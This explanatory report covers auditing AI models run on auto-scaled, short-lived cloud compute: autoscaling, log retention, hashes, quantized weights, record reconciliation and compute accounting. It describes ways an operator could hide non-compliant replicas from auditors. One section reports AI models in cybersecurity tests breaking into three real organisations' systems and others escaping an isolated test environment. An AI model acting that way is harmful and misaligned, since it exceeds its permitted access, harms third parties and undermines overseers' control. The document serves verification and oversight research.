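# Verifying how AI models are run on short-lived, auto-scaled compute

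## How auto-scaled compute runs AI models and what an auditor finds afterwards

Companies that offer AI models to many users rarely run them on a fixed set of computers. Software starts extra copies of a model when more requests arrive and destroys them when demand falls, sometimes within minutes. This auto-scaled compute saves money on idle capacity, but it makes it harder to check later how the models ran. A law, licence or contract may allow a model to run only under certain conditions, such as a given version with given safeguards. An auditor who checks a month later will find that most of the copies they need to inspect no longer exist.

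The operator runs the model and must show compliance, and the auditor checks the operator's claim (technical papers often call them the "prover" and "verifier"). An instance is one running copy of a machine, virtual machine or container, from its creation to its destruction. A replica is an instance that serves a copy of an AI model. An autoscaler is software that creates and destroys instances as demand changes, and an orchestrator is software that decides which machine each instance runs on and starts it there.

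### An example fleet

An operator might have 1,200 identical machines, each with room for one replica. In one day, 1,000 replicas run for the full 24 hours, and 9,000 burst replicas run for ten minutes each. The rules require a safety classifier, a second, smaller model that screens requests and answers for forbidden content. Ninety of the burst replicas run with the classifier switched off. The day's total is 24,000 + 1,500 = 25,500 replica-hours, of which 15 break the rules.

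The size of the violation depends on the unit used to measure it. It covers 1% of the burst replicas and 0.9% of all replicas, but about 0.06% of the replica-hours, because burst replicas make up nine tenths of all replicas but under 6% of the running time.

That lopsidedness is realistic. In the production cloud that *LAVA* (2024) describes, 88% of virtual machines last less than an hour, yet the longer-lived ones take 98% of the resources. *Coach* (2025) found the same pattern in another cloud, where the 28% of virtual machines that lasted more than a day used about 96% of the processor time. Both figures cover all virtual machines, not only those that serve AI models. If anything, the example fluctuates too little, because its peak can be at most 13% above its average, whereas published records of requests to language models show peaks of 2 to 20 times the average.

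### The life of one burst replica

Suppose that shortly before 14:00 the 1,000 long-running replicas have on average 4.6 requests each in progress, and that the operator's target is four. (Four is the target that *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) gives for a real grammar-annotation service on Amazon's cloud.) Kubernetes, a widely used open-source orchestrator, comes with an autoscaler, and Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives its rule in one line:

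desired replicas = ⌈current replicas × measured load ÷ target load⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. Here the result is 1,000 × 4.6 ÷ 4 = 1,150, so the autoscaler requests 150 more replicas. By default it repeats the calculation every 15 seconds, ignores deviations of up to 10% from the target, and can double the number of replicas in a single step. It scales down more slowly, using the highest result from the past five minutes, so that a brief lull does not remove replicas needed for the next peak. In its survey *State of Containers and Serverless*, the monitoring company Datadog found that adoption of this autoscaler rose from about 55% early in 2024 to over 64% in the third quarter of 2025.

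Other autoscalers try to predict demand and start replicas in advance. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) treats this difference as the main distinction in the field. Either way, the number of replicas runs ahead of demand or lags behind it, so an auditor cannot work out from request records alone how many replicas existed at a given minute.

The orchestrator now picks a machine for each new replica. In Kubernetes, it places pods, each made up of one or more containers that run together on one machine. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, every pod receives a unique ID, goes to one machine and never moves to another. If that machine fails, a nearly identical pod can replace the lost one, possibly under the same name but with a new ID. Anyone who counts names instead of IDs may therefore undercount the pods.

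The machine downloads the image, which is the stored package of software from which instances start, and launches the containers. After that the model server itself has to start. Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Ice*, timed this for vLLM, a popular open-source model server, and split the process into six steps:

1. The server framework starts and detects the hardware.
2. It loads the tokenizer, the component that turns text into numbers.
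3. It builds the model's structure and copies the weights, the model's learned parameters, into the memory of the graphics processor (GPU).
4. It compiles the model into fast low-level code.
5. It makes a trial run to measure how much memory remains for requests in progress.
6. It records the sequence of GPU operations so that it can launch them faster later.

A model with 3 billion parameters took 20.32 seconds to pass through all six on an Nvidia H100, not counting the time to start the container and fetch weights from remote storage. Real cold starts can take far longer. *CoCoScale* (2026) reports up to 241 seconds, which would be about 40% of the lifetime of a replica that exists for ten minutes.

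These minutes matter most to an auditor. The image determines the software, the weights determine the model version, and the settings the server reads at start-up determine the safeguards. In the example fleet, the ninety offending replicas start from the same image and weights as the other 8,910 burst replicas but differ in one setting.

The replica then serves requests until demand falls and the orchestrator deletes its pod. By default, the software in the pod has 30 seconds to finish its work, send any remaining records elsewhere, and shut down. The machine then reclaims the pod's memory, and Kubernetes destroys any storage volume tied to the pod's lifetime, even if an identical pod replaces it.

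Because cold starts are slow, some operators avoid this full cycle by keeping surplus instances loaded in a warm pool instead of ending them. *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026) describes cold starts as too slow to handle bursts on large models and relies on "hot switching", which skips the full start-up and changes serving capacity within seconds. Under such schemes, one instance may go in and out of service many times, and a list of creations and deletions will not show when it was serving. The grammar service does end its surplus replicas, but it waits 20 minutes between scale-down steps, so its burst replicas probably last longer than the ten minutes assumed here.

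### What remains the next morning

Very little of this leaves a lasting record unless the operator arranges for one. Kubernetes' *Logging Architecture* describes the defaults for keeping what programs print, and its *kube-apiserver*, the manual page for the orchestrator's central server, describes the defaults for recording what the orchestrator did.

| Trace | Where it sits | How long it lasts by default |
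|---|---|---|
| Weights in memory, requests in progress | The machine | Until the replica ends |
| Temporary files in the pod's own volume | The machine's disk | Until the pod's deletion |
| Logs that the containers print | The machine's disk | Five files of 10 MiB per container, and only while the pod stays on the machine |
| The pod's entry: ID, machine, image, status | The orchestrator's database | Until the pod's deletion |
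| Events, such as the choice of a machine or the start of a container | The orchestrator's database | One hour |
| Audit log of requests to the orchestrator | A file that the operator names | Does not exist unless the operator sets it up |
| Image and stored weights | The operator's storage | As long as the operator keeps them |

One of the ninety replicas is created at 14:00 and destroyed at 14:10, and its printed logs are deleted with it. The events recording its start expire at about 15:00, and those recording its end at about 15:10. An auditor who arrives the next morning finds the image and weights in order, and a machine that has since run other replicas. By default, nothing remains that links the wrong setting to a particular replica, or even shows that the replica existed.

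Long-running replicas also lose evidence. The default five log files of 10 MiB each hold a full day only if the container writes less than about 0.6 KiB a second. Above that rate, new entries replace those from earlier in the day. The usual remedy is a logging agent on every machine that copies the logs to separate storage, which Kubernetes does not supply. Whether an auditor should believe those copies depends on how the operator designed the logs. A cloud provider that runs Kubernetes for its customers can also choose different default retention periods.

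### Virtual machines, containers, functions and sandboxes

"Short-lived compute" covers several things with different lifetimes. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (Sabanic, Misono and colleagues, 2025) reports boot times of 3.7 seconds for an ordinary virtual machine and about 8.3 seconds for a confidential one, which the processor's hardware protects from the owner of the physical machine. Virtual machines run for anywhere from minutes to months.

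A container is lighter because it isolates a group of programs but shares the operating system's core with other containers. The *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) from Sysdig, a security vendor, states that 60% of containers last one minute or less. SecurityBrief UK's *Sysdig reveals cloud security trends in new 2025 report* (2025) quotes Sysdig's founder as saying that half of containers lasted at least five minutes in 2019. These are the vendor's own figures and cover containers of every kind. A container that serves a large model probably lasts longer than most, since it would barely have time to start up in one minute.

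With serverless functions, the customer supplies only code, and the cloud provider decides where and when to run it. *REDUCIO* (Ramaswamy, Zhang and Ahmad, 2026) gives a function's typical lifetime as a few seconds. In a sample from Microsoft's Azure cloud used by Sabanic and colleagues, 4,000 functions ran a total of 3.8 million times in half an hour, or about 2,100 times a second. Sabanic and colleagues also note that a confidential virtual machine often takes longer to boot than the function takes to run, which is a problem for any check done during boot.

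AI agents, meaning models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line, add another kind of short-lived compute. Operators commonly run the code an agent writes in a sandbox, which is a container or small virtual machine with restricted access to other systems, and discard the sandbox after the task. Nobody seems to have published sandbox lifetimes comparable to the figures above. Sandboxes probably last about as long as their tasks, from seconds for a calculation to hours for a long programming job. A sandbox need not contain a model, but a rule about which tools a model may use can be broken there even when nothing is wrong with the replica.

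These kinds can also nest, as when a container runs inside a virtual machine. Two people counting "instances" in the same data centre can therefore honestly reach different totals. The example fleet avoids this by allowing only one replica per machine.

### Why a yearly inspection fails

In a conventional inspection, the inspector picks machines from a list of equipment, visits them and examines what they run. This works where software stays on the same machines for months, because what the inspector sees on one day is a fair guide to the rest of the year.

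In the example fleet, the inspection fails even though the list of 1,200 machines is accurate. Suppose the inspector has the advantage of arriving at a random moment on the day of the violation and examining every machine at once. If the ninety replicas ran one after another, they covered 15 of the 24 hours, so the inspector has a 62.5% chance of finding one running. If they all ran at the same time, they were there for only ten minutes, and the chance is 0.7%. If the inspector instead visits once at a random moment in the year, and the violation is confined to a single day, the chance is about 0.17% even when the replicas ran one after another. Real inspectors are also slower, and at ten minutes per machine they would need 200 hours to examine the whole fleet.

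Choosing machines more cleverly does not help much, because the rule applies to instances and the auditor only has a list of machines. The auditor needs a list of all 10,000 instances, which the orchestrator by default deletes before the day is over. The list of machines still gives an upper limit on how much could have run.

### The operator, the auditor and the cloud provider

Many operators rent their machines from a cloud provider, which has its own records. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that providers should act as record keepers and verifiers for regulators. They point out that a provider has, at a minimum, billing information and access to basic technical data on how its hardware is used. It could probably use this data to estimate how much computing a customer consumed and to tell large-scale training apart from everyday use of a model.

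Heim and colleagues say that a provider cannot currently verify finer details, such as whether a customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. In the example fleet, a provider might confirm the 25,500 hours but would be unlikely to notice that a classifier was missing in 15 of them. The provider is also not always independent of the operator. Some AI companies run their own data centres, and others have exclusive partnerships with a provider, which then has an interest in their success.

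How much an auditor can rely on a piece of evidence depends on the operator who supplies it. The same ninety replicas could have come about in three ways.

A careless operator left the classifier off by mistake. An engineer disabled it in a settings file while debugging, and the autoscaler started ninety replicas with that file's settings before anyone noticed. This operator gives the auditor everything it has, and the gaps in its records are accidental.

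A corner-cutting operator knowingly drops the classifier at peak load. A manager has allowed the team to do this because the classifier uses computing time that is scarce during a burst. The operator forges nothing, but it lets records expire on schedule, answers only what the auditor asks and takes care to follow the rules on the day of a visit.

An operator determined to hide its activity has control of the orchestrator, the machines and the logs, and the skill to alter them all. It can delete the ninety entries, rewrite them, or start the replicas outside the orchestrator. An auditor can therefore place little trust in evidence that depends only on the operator's own software.

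### Hashes and digital signatures

Two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures, make it harder to alter a record unnoticed. A hash is a short value that a program computes from data of any length; SHA-256, a common standard, always produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing "on" to "off" in a settings file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. An auditor who received the hash of a log in March can therefore check in December whether the operator's copy has changed, without having stored the log. A digital signature also lets the auditor check where the data came from. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a value from the data, normally from its hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value against the data. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the use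 of both tools in a confidential virtual machine, where the system computes SHA-256 hashes of the software it loads and the processor signs a report containing them.

Neither a hash nor a signature proves that a log is accurate. A hash shows that the log has not changed since the auditor received the hash, so if the hash arrives a month late, changes made during that month go undetected. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the log. If the key is on the operator's own server, the operator can sign a false log.

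## What it means to run a model only under permitted conditions

Suppose the operator of the example fleet tells the auditor that the approved model ran with its safety classifier, in a permitted data centre, for registered customers, within the agreed usage limit, and never in any other way. The auditor has to check each part of this claim separately because each needs different evidence. Some parts can also stop being true while an instance is running.

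| Part of the claim | What the auditor has to establish | What can change while the instance runs |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | The weights in memory are the approved ones | Some servers can load extra weights without a restart |
| Which safeguards and tools | The classifier screened every request, and the model could reach only permitted tools and networks | Someone can change a setting or open a network path |
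| Where | The machine stood in a permitted place | A pod stays on its machine, but a provider can move a running virtual machine |
| For whom | The rule allowed each user | The user can change with every request |
| How much | Total use stayed within the limit | The total grows with every request, across all instances |
| Only | No other runs took place | Nothing, because this part concerns the whole fleet |

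The word "only" is the hardest part of the claim to verify. If 90 of the day's 10,000 replicas broke the conditions, the claim is false, even if the auditor has perfect evidence that the other 9,910 complied. Even perfect evidence about every replica on a list can't show that the model ran only under permitted conditions unless the list is complete. A limit on use also applies across instances, so the fleet can break it even if no single replica does anything wrong. For example, if a licence allowed 25,000 replica-hours a day, the fleet's 25,500 would exceed it.

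### Same model, different conditions

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both share one underlying model, and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. An auditor therefore probably couldn't tell from a hash of the weights which of the two a replica was serving. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, so two answers in the same conversation can come from different models even when the system is working as intended.

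On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from both models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports, however, that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as a licence requirement that treats remote access to a model as an export, a reading that the department's earlier advisory opinions had rejected. At least one Anthropic customer has challenged the order in court.

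The order restricted access by nationality and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Proof of where the machines or users were would therefore not have shown compliance. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The permitted conditions changed again within weeks. Mayer Brown reports that on June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) dates the end of the whole order to June 30. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that the department can reimpose the order if Anthropic fails to meet its commitments.

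A Mythos 5 replica serving a foreign employee of one of those partners could therefore have been lawful on June 11, unlawful on June 13 and lawful again on June 27. To judge a ten-minute replica, the auditor needs to know what it ran and when it started and ended. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the order took effect at once. A ten-minute replica started at 5:15 that day would have been running both before and after the rules changed.

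### Four things to verify

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, offer the most systematic way of dividing up the auditor's work. Their working paper deals mainly with agreements between states, though the party proving compliance can also be a private company. In their scheme the operator first declares what computing hardware it has and how it used it. The auditor then has four subgoals:

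- 1.A: check that declared runs happened as claimed.
- 1.B: check that those runs, taken as described, obey the rule.
- 2.A: check that known data centres did no undeclared work.
- 2.B: check that the operator has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

If all four hold, no large-scale use can have broken the rule.

The ninety replicas could fail any of the first three, depending on what the operator declares. If the operator lists them as running with the classifier, the declaration is false. If it lists them as running without the classifier, the declaration is accurate but the runs break the rule. If it leaves them out, they are undeclared work in a known data centre.

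Short lifetimes make false declarations much harder to catch, because the instance is gone by the time the auditor reads the declaration and could compare the two. They also make undeclared work easier to hide. A fleet that scales with demand has to keep spare machines, and a spare machine looks idle again after an undeclared replica has run on it for ten minutes. Compute accounting is meant to detect such work by checking that declared workloads fill all the time the hardware could have supplied.

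Short-lived instances make it little harder to check an accurate declaration against the rule. The image and the weights usually outlive the instance, so the auditor can test them months later, and a program can read 10,000 entries almost as easily as ten. Finding hidden data centres still depends on detecting buildings, power use and chips, which remain after an instance shuts down. However, an autoscaler may be able to rent machines from a second cloud provider during a peak, and the auditor would then need to know about that provider too.

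An operator that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one of the four checks and will presumably choose the weakest. Baker and colleagues therefore treat a scheme's overall chance of catching a violation as roughly that of its weakest check. If an auditor would catch false declarations 95% of the time, rule-breaking entries 99%, undeclared work 20% and hidden data centres 80%, the scheme's overall chance of catching a violation is about 20%. This approximation ignores operators who split a violation into small pieces across several checks. It also doesn't describe careless operators, who don't choose where their mistakes fall.

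### Six layers of evidence, and a problem of scale

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle serve all four subgoals, so an auditor could combine several and rely less on any one. They designed the layers for "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months supply about 2.9 million chip-hours. If each machine in the example fleet held eight chips, the ninety replicas used 120 chip-hours, and repeating the violation every day for a year would bring the total to only 43,800.

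Baker and colleagues accept this limit. For a rule about training data, for example, their scope includes checking that 90% of the data complies but may not include checking 100%, because someone could break the 100% rule with very little computing. A requirement to run a model only under permitted conditions is also a 100% rule. Baker and colleagues suggest that two of the layers might still work at small scale. The last column of the table applies their reasoning to the example fleet.

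| Layer | Source of the evidence | Could it reveal ninety ten-minute replicas? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips run only approved system software and record traces of their work | Possibly, since it can cover everything a chip runs |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips, for comparison with the declaration | Possibly, if the taps capture enough of the traffic |
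| Analog sensors | Meters measure such things as power use, for comparison with the declared work | Unlikely, because so small a use falls within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report what they know | Only if somebody knows |
| Interviews | The auditor questions staff and looks for inconsistencies | Only if somebody knows |
| National intelligence | States use human, cyber and signals intelligence | Unlikely for a violation of this size |

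The three layers that depend on people work differently for the three kinds of operator. The careless operator's staff have nothing to report, because they have not noticed the mistake. The manager or anyone on the team at the corner-cutting operator might talk. An operator determined to hide its activity can involve very few people, so Baker and colleagues doubt that these layers would catch small deployments.

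The technical layers are also less mature than they look in a table. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around both chip-based and external devices until research on them advances substantially.

### What counts as the same model

A rule that names an approved model must specify how much the model can change before it counts as a different one. Suppose the example operator received approval for one file of weights, and the auditor holds its hash. Three common engineering changes would each make it unclear whether that approval still applies.

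The operator might run a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, say four instead of sixteen, to save memory. Its hash will not match the approved one, and the approved hash gives no way of telling which quantized copy is genuine. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write the relationship as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where Q is the quantized file and T the conversion that produces it from the full weights W. The other inputs are the recipe θ, which sets how many bits each part of the model gets, calibration data C, which records which weights matter most, accompanying parts M such as the tokenizer, and the computing environment E.

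The environment in which the weights are converted can affect the resulting file. The conversion divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number, which is later multiplied by a scale shared across the block. A program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. Different processors and compilers round intermediate results slightly differently, which can lead the search to a different scale and change the stored bytes. Two honest engineers can therefore start from the same weights and produce files with different hashes.

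Liu and Tsai measured how often an outsider could repeat the conversion exactly. They were able to assess 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None recorded enough about the environment, although 148 had obtainable weights and calibration data. Liu and Tsai also tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published details, they reproduced none of the 4-bit files. After they supplied the missing recipe and one compiler setting, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on one common type of processor, and five of eight on another.

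These files are mostly for people who run models on their own computers, so the zero probably reflects the habits of volunteers and small publishers. A commercial operator makes or chooses its own quantized copy and could easily record every input. Liu and Tsai also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on all the platforms they tested, with a measured quality loss of only 0.06%. This is one of the easier problems for an auditor, because the file remains after the instance shuts down and the auditor can repeat the conversion later.

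The auditor should insist on an exact match. In Liu and Tsai's tests, tolerating the differences between honest conversions would have let a cheat alter up to about 0.2% of the weights, and their statistical tests missed one targeted edit. A signature from whoever made the copy does not solve this, since a cheat can sign a doctored file too. Even an exact match shows only that the conversion was faithful. Quantization can change how a model behaves, so a careful rule would require safety tests on the copy that runs.

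An operator can also fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour, and loading it beside the original. The approved file's hash doesn't change, so an auditor who checks only that file will pass a model whose behaviour may have changed a great deal. Fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals, which makes an adapter at least as serious as a missing classifier. The auditor needs a list of everything the server loaded, including any adapters added after start-up, which some servers allow.

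The system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before each user's request, is even harder to specify. It is ordinary input, so changing it doesn't alter the weights or the image, and the operator can use a different prompt for every customer or request. Requiring new approval for every spelling correction would be excessive. But if approval was based on tests with a particular prompt, removing that prompt's safety instructions changes the conditions under which the model passed. A workable rule might fix certain passages and let the operator change the rest. The evidence would then have to cover each request.

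### An offline test that was online

A run can break the rule even when every item on the operator's list is correct. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of what its models could do in simulated attacks. Anthropic ran them without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public services, in order to measure the underlying model. Anthropic says this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. It believed the environment had no internet access, and the models were told so in the prompt. But because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, access was open, and models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

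In terms of the table at the start of this section, the tests used the intended model, omitted safeguards deliberately and were run by an authorized user, but the model could reach networks it should not have been able to reach. If an auditor had asked, Anthropic would have declared in good faith that the tests ran offline. Auditors therefore need to check that runs happened as declared, even when nobody is lying.

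The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began looking on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed a break-out of its own, and had found all three incidents by the next day. It could do this because it had kept the transcripts of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. It had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Six of those runs, about one in 23,500, led to the break-ins. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had roughly a 4% chance of including any of them. More runs probably broke the condition, since a run with open internet access did so even if the model never used the connection. Testing the network directly before each run would have caught those cases too, and Anthropic lists such checks among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. This account comes from Anthropic, which at the time of publication was still discussing an independent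 review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The OpenAI case involved a different failure. According to Anthropic's summary, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Checking the environment's settings before the run might have found nothing wrong. Verifiers therefore need evidence of both how an instance started and what it did afterwards.

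### What current rules ask for

Few current or forthcoming rules come close to this level of detail. Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory audits with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. California and New York already had laws on large AI developers, but Illinois added a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The threshold is $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, and the audit duty starts on January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

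A summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft describes the audit as a check that the developer complies with its own published safety framework. How closely the auditor must examine individual instances therefore depends largely on what the developer has promised. An auditor can check a promise to "maintain appropriate safeguards" with little more than a review of policies, but a promise that a classifier screens every public request means that every replica must serve the public only with the classifier running. Because vaguer promises are easier to keep, developers may have a reason to avoid specific ones.

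Developers also have some say over what counts as a changed model. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Act requires a report before a developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" model. In an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly asked developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. Two developers could reasonably disagree about whether adding the same adapter is a substantial modification.

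Evidence can also expire before the Act's reporting deadlines. According to Carahsoft, the Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning of it. An operator that has kept Kubernetes' default of retaining events for one hour may have lost the record of which instances were involved before it starts writing the report. LegiScan mentions retention requirements for audit results, but these don't help if the logs themselves are gone.

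Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep any of these logs that they control for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet, and they will not cover a general-purpose model unless it forms part of a high-risk system. Under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to enforce its powers to demand documents from providers and to evaluate the models, with access to source code if necessary. Such an evaluation examines the model on the day of the test, so the Commission would depend on documents the provider had kept to find out what a replica did earlier.

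Six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the full text. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord does not mention logs, instances or how long to keep evidence. The external auditor should assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". A thorough assessment would include whether the classifier was on in short-lived replicas, but the companies have not yet agreed on the standards.

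Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Unlike a yearly auditor, these evaluators can see settings files and deployment plans before the replicas start. They still cannot watch 9,000 burst replicas a day, so they would need automatic records, as any other auditor does.

A technical standard from the European standards body ETSI, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), comes closest to requiring such records. It covers the computers that host AI models. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, the standard calls for secure boot, which helps ensure that nobody has altered the system software, and for logs protected against alteration and deletion, so that auditors and investigators can use them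 later. It also provides for a "model bill of materials", a verifiable record of how a model was produced. The article does not mention how long an operator must keep the logs or whether the logs must identify each instance. An operator could protect its logs perfectly and still be unable to list every replica it ran.

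## Accounting for every instance

An auditor who cannot examine every replica has to draw a sample from a list, called the sampling frame. A replica missing from that list cannot be selected. Suppose the operator of the example fleet lists 9,910 replicas and leaves out the 90 that ran without the classifier. The auditor could then examine every replica on the list and still find nothing wrong.

Gaps in such lists are often not random. The debugging file that switched off the careless operator's classifier could easily have also switched off the agent that copies logs to storage. The operator would then have lost its records of the replicas that broke the rule.

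For each instance, the list should give the unique ID, the machine, the start and end times, and hashes of the image and settings. The auditor can check the list for contradictions before consulting anyone else. The example fleet allows one replica per machine, so if two entries put different replicas on one machine at the same time, they cannot both be right.

### Reconciling five kinds of record

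Starting a replica usually leaves traces in several systems, and the auditor can compare them to find entries that one system has lost.

| Record | What one entry stands for | Who usually keeps it | Why a replica may not show up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator events | The start or end of one instance | The operator | The entry expired, someone deleted it, or the replica started outside the orchestrator |
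| Image downloads | One machine fetching one image | The operator, or a company that hosts its images | The machine already had a copy |
| Key requests | One start that needed a key to decrypt the weights | The operator, or an outside key service | The replica got the key from another replica |
| Cloud bill | A period for which the operator rented a machine | The cloud provider | The bill covers machines, whatever ran on them |
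| Machine inventory | One physical machine | The owner of the data centre | The inventory covers machines, whatever ran on them |

These records count different things, so their totals should not match. The 9,000 burst replicas share the 200 machines that the long-running replicas leave free, which is 45 replicas per machine. If each of those machines downloads the image once and reuses it, the image store records 200 downloads for 9,000 starts. The bill shows 28,800 machine-hours if the operator rents all 1,200 machines around the clock, and about 25,500 if it pays only while replicas run. Key requests come closest to a count of replicas, if the operator stores the weights encrypted and every replica must request the key when it starts.

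When two records lose entries for unrelated reasons, their overlap can be used to estimate how many entries are missing from both. Suppose the orchestrator's events cover 9,900 replicas, the key log covers 9,800, and 9,702 appear in both. The key log then contains 98% of the replicas in the orchestrator's events. If it also contains 98% of all replicas, the true total is 9,800 ÷ 0.98 = 10,000. The two records together list 9,998, so about two replicas are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by tagging some and counting how many fish in a second catch have tags. The estimate is too low if one cause removes the same entries from both records, as the debugging file might.

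Two records are independent for this purpose if no single party can alter both. The operator controls the orchestrator's event log, and also the records of image downloads and key requests if it runs those servers. Agreement among these three records is fair evidence that few entries were lost through carelessness, but an operator determined to hide its activity could rewrite all three. The orchestrator's log and an outside key service's log make a much better pair, because different parties keep them and both record individual starts. The orchestrator's log and the cloud bill are also independent, as long as the provider has no stake in the operator, but the bill can only confirm hours. A provider's bill and its inventory come from the same company, so their agreement adds little.

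If the concealing operator deletes the ninety entries from the orchestrator, an outside key service would still show 10,000 requests against the orchestrator's 9,910 entries, and the auditor could ask about the difference. The operator's best way to avoid this is to have one declared replica request the key and pass it to the ninety hidden replicas, so that they appear in neither record.

Inspectors can check an inventory by visiting, but they can be deceived there too. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe the indictment that year of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly replaced machines already shipped illegally to China with non-working dummy servers that carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to test that equipment works. Testing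 is especially important in a fleet with spare machines, because nobody expects those to be doing anything while idle. A hundred dummies among the 200 spare machines could take the place of a hundred real ones running elsewhere, which would supply 2,400 machine-hours a day.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting starts from the hardware, so it can limit the amount of hidden work even if every record of that work is gone. For one day of the example fleet, the simplest version has three steps:

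1. Work out what the hardware could supply: 1,200 machines × 24 hours = 28,800 machine-hours.
2. Add up the declared use: 25,500 machine-hours.
3. Subtract to get the unexplained remainder: 3,300 machine-hours, or about 11.5% of the supply.

The remainder is 220 times as large as the 15 machine-hours the violation took. It has room for 19,800 ten-minute replicas, more than twice the number of burst replicas the operator declared. If the operator leaves the ninety replicas out of its declaration, the declared use falls to 25,485 hours and the remainder rises to 3,315, an increase of less than half a percent. An auditor who doesn't know the true remainder has no reason to question the higher figure.

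If the operator instead lists the ninety replicas as running with the classifier, the remainder stays at 3,300. Compute accounting adds up how long machines ran, so it cannot detect that they ran under the wrong conditions.

Accounting is more useful against large workloads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that a data centre keep a registry of what its chips do, let others verify it, and argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. With eight chips per machine, the example fleet leaves 26,400 chip-hours unexplained each day. A hidden project of 2.9 million chip-hours, the equivalent of 2,000 chips for two months, would need about 110 days even if it used all the unexplained time. The auditor can therefore rule out such a project running from start to finish within a month, but not within a year.

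### How auto-scaling enlarges the remainder

All 3,300 unexplained hours in the example are idle reserve. Each of the 200 spare machines runs burst replicas for 7.5 hours a day and sits idle for the other 16.5. A real fleet would probably leave more hours unexplained, because demand in the example fluctuates so little. Average use is 1,062.5 machines. If the operator kept enough machines for a peak of twice that, it would need 2,125, which could supply 51,000 machine-hours a day, and half of those hours would be unexplained. At a peak of twenty times the average, 95% would be unexplained. Operators have good reason to find other uses for so much idle hardware, but they would have to declare each one separately.

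Start-up time adds uncertainty because operators can count it in different ways. One operator might declare a replica's hours from its creation, and another from its first request. The slowest cold start that *CoCoScale* reports takes 241 seconds. If 9,000 burst replicas a day each took that long to start, the two methods would differ by about 600 machine-hours a day, which is 40 times the size of the violation, even if both operators were honest. The audit rules therefore need to define when a replica's declared hours begin and end.

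A crash can destroy the record of when a replica ended. In the example, the gap between burst replicas on a spare machine averages 22 minutes, so each missing end time leaves about 22 minutes of machine time uncertain. If 1% of the burst replicas had no recorded end time, about 33 machine-hours would be uncertain, more than twice the size of the violation.

The operator can shrink the remainder by switching spare machines off and letting the auditor confirm this with electricity meters. Baker and colleagues suggest a meter on the power unit that feeds each server. If the meters showed that machines were switched off for 3,000 of the 3,300 idle hours, the remainder would fall to 300 hours, still 20 times the violation. Scaling would be slower, because a switched-off machine has to boot before it can start a replica.

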